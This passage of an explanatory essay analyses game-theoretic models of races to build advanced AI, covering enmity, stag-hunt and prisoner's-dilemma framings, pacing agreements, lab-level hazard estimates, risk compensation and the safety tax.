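In the bottom row, the two gaps are equal and the fixed loss drops out of the formula. The contestants take the same 39.3% risk as contestants who could lose only the prize, and they would still take it if the disaster were a thousand times worse.

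This undermines the most reassuring result of the earlier sections, that a fixed loss far larger than the prize keeps the risk low. The company that counted every American life had a fixed loss of 850 times the prize. It accepts a risk of about 0.06% if losing the race does it no harm, but 4.9% if losing is a tenth as bad as disaster. When the fixed loss is very large, the size of the prize hardly matters, and the risk stays below 1% only if losing is no more than about 2% as bad as disaster.

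If losing is worse than disaster, the risk rises above the 39.3% ceiling. In the example, it reaches 53% when losing is 14 times as bad as winning is good, and 63% at 19 times. Beyond that point the formula no longer applies, because even a contest with no risk of disaster and equal odds of winning and losing would be worse on average than disaster. Each contestant would then rather make disaster certain than keep competing at that level of effort.

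### Enmity in the first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model of a race to build dangerous AI. It uses the term "enmity" for the fear of losing. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

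Enmity here is (W − L) / (W + D), so the risk in the worked model is 1 − e^(−enmity/2).

Their race differs from the worked model. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so it can raise its score only by giving up safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first, so the most capable team is certain to win if everyone is equally careful. The winner's safety level is the chance that no disaster happens.

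When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and the maximum capability is 1, a team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. Winning rather than losing is worth the enmity times the chance of survival. But lowering safety also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. At an enmity of 1, the gain and the loss balance when safety is 50%.

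If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough of a lead to discourage the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety below the leader's by the full lead. This is not worthwhile if the leader's safety is no higher than its lead divided by the enmity, so the leader chooses that level. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is 20% safe at an enmity of 1 and 40% safe at an enmity of 0.5.

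The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams with a maximum capability of 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk when the risk is above zero, but the size of the reduction depends on what the teams know. When each team knows only its own capability, nearly friendly teams still run a 39% risk. Weak teams cut safety to keep pace, which brings the scores so close together that a team could overtake many possible rivals with a small further cut. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capability. If capability counts for more, with a maximum of 2, the risk at full enmity is 0% with no information,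 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, and enmity and maximum capability both equal to 1, the risk is 80% with no information and 83% in the other two cases.

Later models relaxed different assumptions of this one. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, allowed the less capable side to win by luck. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* showed that a windfall clause reduces enmity, because a firm cares less about losing a prize that the winner will mostly give away. For two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk of disaster is 23% with public information and no agreement. A promise to give away everything would reduce the risk to zero, because neither firm would then mind who won. Both firms would be better off if they considered giving the money away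 at most about 40% as bad as disaster.

That condition is hard for a company that wants the money to meet, but easier for people who mainly worry about what a rival would do with the prize.

### When there are only two choices

Many arguments about the AI race use a simpler game in which each side either races or holds back. The payoff from losing sometimes disappears from these games.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, from August 2026, assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds AGI, so each gets 0. If one side builds it alone, that side is certain to come first. Suppose that its AGI causes a disaster with probability q. Its expected payoff is then

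(1 − q)·W − q·D,

which is negative if q is greater than W/(W + D). Above this threshold, neither side would want to break an agreement to hold back, provided that it expected the other to keep to it. The game is then a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each would settle for a rabbit if it expected the other to leave. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

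The formula doesn't include the payoff from losing because a side that breaks the agreement has no opponent and so can't lose. In the worked model, however, both contestants are always competing. A little more effort makes winning slightly more likely and losing slightly less likely, so the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing matters for every increase in effort.

The post correctly concludes that the fear of losing never turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear can still wreck the agreement, because it raises how much each side must trust the other. Suppose that disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good and that q is 20%, twice the threshold. The table shows how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before it will do the same.

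| Payoff from losing | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% |
| As bad as winning is good | 44% |
| As bad as disaster | 80% |

An agreement that needs 80% confidence is much harder to keep than one that needs 29%. The post says that verification and assurance are the hard part, and they get harder the worse losing would be.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI whatever they choose, so the payoff from losing matters even when both are cautious. Each country either follows a baseline path or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability p, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers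 both countries' payoffs by c.

In the notation used here, a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival stays on the baseline path | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays on the baseline path | (W + L)/2 | p·W + (1 − p)·L − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − p)·W + p·L − c | (W + L)/2 − c |

If the rival is cautious, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from a half to 1 − p, at a cost of c. Mutual caution is therefore stable if

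c > (½ − p)·(W − L).

If c is below this threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Mutual caution is stable if the harm from the added danger exceeds 25. If coming second is worth 50, that threshold falls to 12.5. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country always gains something from AGI, which excludes the conquest that many people in this debate fear. If coming second were as bad as coming first is good, the threshold in their formula would be 50.

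In their model, a country whose rival accelerates always does best to accelerate too, because the rival's haste already exposes both countries to the full danger and the second country's haste adds nothing to it. They acknowledge that the result could change if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one.

They also consider a version in which the countries keep to their chosen paths each round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose the harm from the danger is 15 in the example above, which isn't enough to make caution stable in a single round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution becomes stable if it earns each country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating against a cautious rival would. A longer wait for AGI therefore makes restraint easier only if caution earns more before then, and makes it harder if faster development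 does.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a race between two states. Each state chooses either a "moratorium", meaning complete safety, or a faster approach with a 15% risk of disaster if that state wins. A state that chooses the moratorium can still win, and someone builds superintelligence whatever the states choose, so the moratorium is closer to an agreement to build it safely than to an agreement not to build it.

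The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states, using the lower of its settings for technological uncertainty. At that setting, a state that races has an 82% chance of beating a rival that pauses. A safe victory is worth 1. The last row extends the formulas to the case where the loser's payoff is negative.

| Payoff from losing safely | Loss from disaster that makes a mutual pause stable | Loss from disaster that makes a state pause even if its rival races |
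|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| −1 | 4.2 | 18.7 |

Because the winner's safety determines the risk, a state might pause alone to reduce the overall danger if it wins. That isn't possible in RAND's model.

Armstrong and colleagues' scale already allowed the harm from a disaster to exceed the value of winning, though Roussel and colleagues present this as a departure from the earlier work. If the loser gets nothing, a disaster whose harm is 9 times the value of winning corresponds to an enmity of 0.1. The new features of Roussel and colleagues' model are that states have only two choices and don't know whether the more capable side will win.

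Other models leave the danger out of what states want. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Any state that slows down for safety then becomes less secure, so both states reduce safety to the minimum. This measure of security does not include disaster, so the model rules out self-deterrence by assumption. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, considers sabotage as another response to the fear of losing. In his basic game, the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

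### How bad would losing be?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who warned against falling months behind, thinks both economic and military dominance are at stake. Hunter Ash, whom the LessWrong post quotes, says that if a rival secretly built AGI and it worked, "you're absolutely screwed". He argues that nuclear weapons deter attack because the victim can fire back, but a country that had agreed not to build AGI would have no such means of retaliating. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. By the post's formula, even a 50% threshold would mean that disaster was only as bad as winning is good.

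Politicians have made the same case. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They oppose racing, but they take the fear of losing seriously. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that states might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, which would mean treating losing as close to a disaster.

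In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country with nuclear weapons, at least, could survive losing the race to AGI. He points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If a huge lead in wealth and conventional weapons doesn't let the United States conquer North Korea, a lead created by AGI wouldn't let it conquer China.

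AGI could change this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts it could do either. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could add decoys cheaply. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

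Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize less vital territory, such as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also admits that his argument fails if AGI can control minds on a large scale. Rendall and colleagues press this point by comparing people trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AGI could do anything at all, racing to get it first would still make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

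Fearon is less convincing about superintelligence than about AI that is only somewhat better than people. The people most worried about disaster are usually thinking of superintelligence, so he offers the least reassurance about the most dangerous kind of AI.

Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AGI to do. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −99. In the worked model, contestants who know these values run a 1% risk of disaster. If both wrongly believe that losing is half as bad as disaster, they run a 22% risk.

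People who fear losing also tend to assume that the rival's AGI will work. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the contestants to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or soldiers. A city whose enemy has let in a horse full of soldiers hasn't lost a race in any useful sense, and other cities' haste isn't a good enough reason to hurry. Slogans about winning and losing leave out the chance of disaster, but the formula includes it by counting L only when no disaster happens.

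For AI companies, conquest is a less plausible result of losing. The executives of a losing company would still be rich and would probably live under the same government as the winner. They might also receive much of what makes AGI attractive. In the calculation based on Bostrom's 1,400-year life, two contestants accepted a 38% risk of disaster when only the winner lived that long. But a company with a cure for ageing would presumably sell it. If the loser got nine-tenths of the benefit, the risk they accepted would fall to 5%.

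A founder who wants to live for centuries has reason to want someone to build AGI, but much less reason to insist on being first. Racing at high risk makes more sense for a founder who wants the power or the credit, or who believes a rival would use AGI so badly that losing would be nearly as bad as disaster.

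## Pausing and racing over time

Most of the contestants discussed so far chose their effort only once. AI companies can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again, and many people in the industry now want them to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

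A contestant gives up less by slowing down for a while than by quitting, because it can speed up again if its rival doesn't cooperate. Whether the contestant gains anything by slowing down depends on how dangerous the race is, what the rival does next, and how much safer the technology becomes in the meantime.

### A safety threshold that rises

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to advance their technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers know how to control, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Both firms face a risk of disaster only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and this risk can grow as the leader moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. Development has no direct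 cost.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at a rate of α − β. If both advance at speed g, exactly along the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. Firms that race forever are certain to suffer a disaster eventually, but they may still prefer racing because their profits grow faster until the disaster, which could come late.

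The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in a single number, the effective hazard, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it really is. If the firms discount future profits at a rate r, each unit of current profit is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever, and

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race forever.

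Racing is worth more when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is the growth the firms would give up by slowing down together.

A leader that slows down alone gives up more. Its rival keeps racing and eroding the leader's profits, so the leader loses (1 − g)α of its own growth and gets nothing in return. Slowing down is still worthwhile if λ is above (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs divide the possible races into three kinds.

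| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so self-deterrence works without agreement or trust. Between the cutoffs, fear of disaster makes both firms prefer pacing, but each slows down only if it expects the other to do the same. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so this region is widest when a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits most.

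Neither cutoff depends on the level of profits, because the size of the prize cancels out, as it did in the worked model when effort cost little and there was no fixed loss. But restraint is harder when the prize grows faster with capability. Doubling α and β doubles both cutoffs. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth.

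### What a leader gains by slowing down

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. They set the effective hazard between the two, at 0.9. Two level firms would then each get 0.40 per unit of current profit from pacing and 0.34 from racing.

Now suppose one firm is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is just 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The last row of the table comes from their formulas.

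| Leader | Rival, once level | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slows down until the rival is level, then races | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slows down and keeps pacing | Paces | 0.3699 |

The leader behaves identically in the last two rows until the rival catches up. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% if the rival keeps racing and raises it by about 7% if the rival paces. A leader that thinks its rival has even a 17% chance of pacing would therefore do better to slow down. Racing remains an equilibrium because each firm in it is sure that the other will race.

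If the effective hazard were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the leader would get 0.3226 from racing throughout and 0.3274 from slowing down until its rival caught up. It would therefore slow down even with no prospect of cooperation.

Fear of disaster can keep firms near a safe path, but even a high effective hazard may not restrain them if they are already far above the threshold. In this model, existing technology stays dangerous until safety research catches up, so firms that pause still run a risk. In the example, two level firms that are more than about 0.65 units above the threshold do better to race forever. Racing for only 1.3 units of time would take them that far.

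A firm that is behind races in every version of this equilibrium. Its racing adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents an earlier model without this assumption, in which two states develop a risky technology. Their knowledge grows by chance, and in each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits until it has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. Either state can cause a disaster if it deploys sooner.

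In one of their examples, losing is 30% as bad as disaster. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, they can settle on a safer arrangement, where the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, even though the weaker version is no more dangerous than before. It now expects that if its rival catches up, both will deploy the weaker version instead of the stronger one, so it loses less by being caught. Fudenberg and Koh's leader slows down for much the same reason.

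In their example, the leader never waits when losing is 60% as bad as disaster, even as the risk of the most powerful version approaches 50%. If the states are bitter enough enemies and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard may deploy it immediately, even if it is dangerous. Stafford and colleagues found that the overall risk can then fall if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In that case, a pause by the leader would reduce the risk by making the laggard less desperate. But the leader also has a reason to deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

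### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other speeds up. AI companies develop and use new models internally before they release them, so a rival's public products may not show its progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm has a lasting lead.

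If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with or without a lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the lag is, because neither firm would want to race anyway. Between the cutoffs, it can last only if the lag is short enough. The table applies their formula to the example, with a hazard that stays constant above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
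|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, a disaster would take 1.7 units of time on average to occur, and a lag one-twentieth as long is enough to break the agreement. So when the danger is moderate, firms depend on good information about each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

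Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, studies firms that cannot resume development once they stop. Development itself causes the danger, so the risk ends as soon as both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, the technology never advances past a fixed level. If the firms learn of a stop only after a delay, they may race until disaster strikes.

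How quickly firms must notice a rival's pause to rule out endless racing depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. If the unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster every year. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, so even poor monitoring would rule it out.

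Trust is a separate problem. Amodei said at Davos that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slow down. Fudenberg and Koh represent distrust as a chance that the rival is irrational and will never stop. In the same example, if news of a stop arrives instantly, a firm gains by stopping first when it believes there is at least a 5% chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes a year on average, that minimum rises to 11%. Both minimums are low because the alternative is almost certain disaster within a few years.

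Better monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose each firm gives the other only an 8% chance of being rational. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other, the firms can agree to stop together on a set date. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the agreement fails, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm gains by stopping first, and restraint becomes possible again.

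### The value of a month

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the effects of delay using the three-lab model described earlier. Each lab chooses what fraction of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A slower lab has more time for safety research before it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends more time with dangerous systems in use.

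Gan adds up the hazard over the whole race to get the cumulative hazard. A 75% risk of disaster corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. He defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. At racing speed, another month of safety research lowers it by about 0.108 and another month of exposure raises it by about 0.026. The value of a month is therefore about 0.083, which he writes as 8.3% (calculated from unrounded figures). If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add exposure and make disaster more likely, so even labs that cooperated perfectly would not slow down.

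A lab keeps slowing down as long as the value of a month is above what Gan calls its hurdle. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three labs and maximizes their joint payoff, the hurdle is only the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. Some lab wins the prize whatever the pace, so the group loses nothing else by delaying. A racing lab that delays also loses 2.5% a month because its odds of winning get worse. It counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so its hurdle is three times the combined 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

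| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard its research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The danger of disaster makes racing labs hold back. If they ignored it, they would use 95% of their computing power for capability research, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months with an 81% risk of disaster. Self-deterrence cuts that share almost in half but lowers the risk only to 75%. Capability grows more slowly than the computing power used for research, so the cut delays the dangerous systems by just over three months.

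As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, multiplying everything the labs could win by the same number changes nothing. The outcome depends on the ratio of the commercial prize to what a lab keeps whether or not it wins. Gan assumes a ratio of three. With a ratio of one, the labs would spend 8.4% of their computing power on capability research and the risk would be 49%. With a ratio of nine, they would raise that share to the 95% limit.

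One lab acting alone can do little to reduce the risk. When a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. A common rule is less effective if a foreign rival limits how long the labs can wait. If they can wait at most 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47% risk.

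Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not address speed, so the labs in the model would race as fast as before. If audits made safety research more productive, the labs would race faster, since speed would put less at risk. For example, a 25% improvement would cut the risk of disaster from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain in safety.

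### Where the numbers come from

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the number of labs and the judgment that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan uses that judgment to estimate how productive safety research is, assuming the regulation would have the same effect as a particular 12-month pause at the start.

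Gan fitted the contest to an assumption that 50% of computing power goes to capability research, so the 8.3% hurdle is not evidence that labs need such a large reduction in hazard before they will slow down. The comparison between the four cases is more informative, but it depends on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. Removing the reward for arriving early then closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the main scenario.

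Even those percentages depend on which problem Gan removes first, because the two problems reinforce each other. If each lab already accounts for all the hazard that its research adds, removing the reward for arriving early closes only the remaining 39% of the gap in the main scenario and 20% in the milder one.

Gan's method of fitting the contest fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or if the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed. If the risk were 10%, the value of a month at the assumed speed would be only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% hurdle that labs would have without any reward for arriving early. Impatience and disregard for the other labs' losses would then make them race faster than Gan assumed, so the model would explain the race without a contest. The surveys of AI researchers that he cites give a median risk of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that his figure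 applies only if AI goes through a full-speed race, so it should be higher than estimates of the overall risk. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the right figure is near 75%.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole race and can't react to the others. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react, but the numbers in its examples aren't based on any estimate of AI progress or risk. No model discussed here combines realistic numbers with labs that can watch each other, pause and resume.

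### How much safety a pause can buy

A leader that pauses needs to know what it can learn before its rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. It also suggests capping the risk each company may take per month, for example at 1%.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a single lab could keep to a monthly limit close to that one without reaching any stage of development more than 12 months late. In his scenario, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the limit without safety research, so safety knowledge would have to halve it almost six times. If the lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take about 17 months. The lab has 30 months (the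 original 18 plus 12 of delay), but it also has to develop the AI in that time. It cannot meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes.

The most promising plan is to do the safety research first. Computing power in this scenario quadruples every year, so a lab that spent a year only on safety could repeat its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on further safety work. Gan finds that the research productivity this plan requires is at most 21% above the minimum that any plan would require. At that level of productivity, the risk of disaster is 8% instead of 75%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

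A pause reduces risk less if most of the danger comes from existing systems. Stopping development removes the risk of training a stronger and less familiar model, but the current model can still cause a disaster in any month that it remains in use. Only better safety knowledge reduces that risk, and nobody has measured how much knowledge a month of research produces. A lab that thinks a month produces very little has almost no reason to slow down, even if it expects the race to end in disaster.

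## When the technology becomes safer, or is wrongly thought safe

If safety research makes effort less dangerous, or contestants wrongly believe that it has, they have less reason to hold back and so they try harder. The extra effort cancels some or all of a real safety improvement, and it adds to the risk if the improvement is imaginary.

When a technology really becomes safer, people may respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The evidence is especially strong in motor racing. The essay suggests that something similar may have happened in AI, where training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them more reliable. This may have made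 some companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

### Halving the hazard

In the worked model with a prize of 1,000, each contestant exerts 38.6 units of effort and the risk of disaster is 32.0%. If safety research halves the hazard, from 0.01 to 0.005, each contestant raises its effort to 64.4 units and the risk falls only to 27.5%. The risk would fall to 17.6% if the contestants didn't change their effort.

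| Prize | Risk before | Risk after, if effort stayed the same | Risk after contestants adjust | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 7% | 9% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 18% | 28% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 38% | 21% | 37% | 95% |
| Unlimited | 39% | 22% | 39% | 100% |

With an unlimited prize, safety research does not reduce the total risk, because the risk ceiling is the same whatever the hazard. If the hazard halves, the contestants double their effort. *Notes on risk compensation* compares safety work to a technology that makes carrots cheaper to grow. Here effort corresponds to the carrots and risk to the money spent on them, which stays the same if the price halves and people buy twice as many.

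Contestants competing for a prize of 100 keep most of the safety gain, because safety research doesn't reduce the direct cost of effort. When the prize is large, that cost hardly matters, and contestants abandon their restraint as the danger falls. The more self-deterrence restrained them before, the more of the safety gain they lose.

With a prize of 1,000, halving the hazard lowers each contestant's expected payoff from 301 to 298, because the burden of the extra effort outweighs the benefit of the extra safety. Bystanders gain a little from the lower risk. In Gan's model of three AI labs, faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the safety gain.

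### What limits the offset

Contestants can't offset a safety gain if they are already going as fast as they can. Suppose the prize is unlimited but there are only enough chips for each contestant to exert 50 units of effort. Halving the hazard from 0.01 then cuts the risk of disaster from 39% to 22%. If the hazard started at 0.04, though, the contestants would begin at 12.5 units each. The risk would fall only after the first two halvings, because the contestants would offset those by speeding up to 50 units each.

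Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the same pattern in a model by Robert Trager and colleagues. Competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough until companies reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed. Once they reach it, safety improvements always reduce risk, unless they also help researchers raise that limit. Safety research may therefore be most useful when companies pay little attention to safety.

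A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubts that anyone is holding back much now. If the commenter is right, safety work is purely good, because there is no restraint for it to undo. But then fear of disaster isn't slowing the race.

The offset persists even when a disaster imposes a large fixed loss. Suppose that both contestants lose 9 times the prize in a disaster and the direct cost of effort is negligible. The risk is 4.9%, compared with 39% without the fixed loss, but it stays at 4.9% when the hazard halves, because the equilibrium again fixes the product of hazard and effort. The fixed loss can even increase the offset. With a prize of 1,000 and the usual cost of 1 per unit, adding a shared loss of 9,000 raises the share of the safety gain cancelled by extra effort from 69% to 96%. The loss keeps effort so low that its direct cost hardly matters, so danger is almost the only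 restraint on effort.

The offset also depends on which danger the research removes. Suppose that, besides the danger from effort, there is a 20% chance that thieves will steal the finished technology and cause a disaster, however slowly the contestants built it. With an unlimited prize and no fixed loss, the total risk is 51%. Eliminating the danger of theft reduces it to 39%, and the contestants don't speed up, because another unit of effort still reduces their chance of avoiding disaster by the same proportion. Research on dangers that don't depend on speed can therefore reduce risk more than research that makes speed safer.

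Making a technology safer can increase the risk of an accident. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a lab with no rivals that gains more from more capable AI. If the lab prefers life without AI to disaster, it won't deploy AI when the risk of disaster is high enough. If safety work then makes AI safe enough for the lab to deploy, the risk rises from zero. Similarly, if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements did make each flight safer, because airlines gain little from flying recklessly.

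Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk is highly unlikely to increase in an actual AI race, because in its model this happens only under restrictive assumptions. The aircraft example doesn't need those assumptions, but it concerns the decision to start using a technology, and AI companies have already started.

### Cheaper computing power and the safety tax

AI developers need computing power for both speed and safety, so it isn't obvious whether making it cheaper reduces the risk of disaster. Jensen and colleagues built their model to study this question and its link to the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI system that shares human values instead of an equally capable one that doesn't.

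A developer that spends Xp units of computing power on performance reaches a level p, which is proportional to Xp^β. If it spends Xs units on safety, its odds of not causing a disaster are

s = A × Xs^α / p^θ.

Odds of 9 mean a 90% chance of safety. A measures how productive safety research is, while α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power. The safety tax is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. With a prize of 1, each developer's expected payoff is

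σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xs + Xp),

where q is its share of total performance, σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, d is the fixed loss and r is the price of computing power. This is the version in which any developer can cause a disaster.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power increases the risk if θ is greater than α/β and reduces it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. Its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If its own risk was 10%, it rises to 13.6% when θ is 2 and falls to 8.5% when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues found that the equilibrium follows this pattern in every case they computed. They think a substantial safety tax is probably more likely.

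They didn't vary the productivity of safety research, A, directly, but its effect can be calculated from their payoff function. Take two developers with α and β at 0.5, θ at 1, and a fixed loss equal to the prize. If A doubles from 10 to 20, the total risk falls from 16.7% to 11.9%. It would have fallen to 8.9% if the developers had kept their spending the same, so their change in spending cancels 39% of the reduction. The offset is only partial because each developer spends about a tenth of the prize on computing power, and that cost still restrains the developer.

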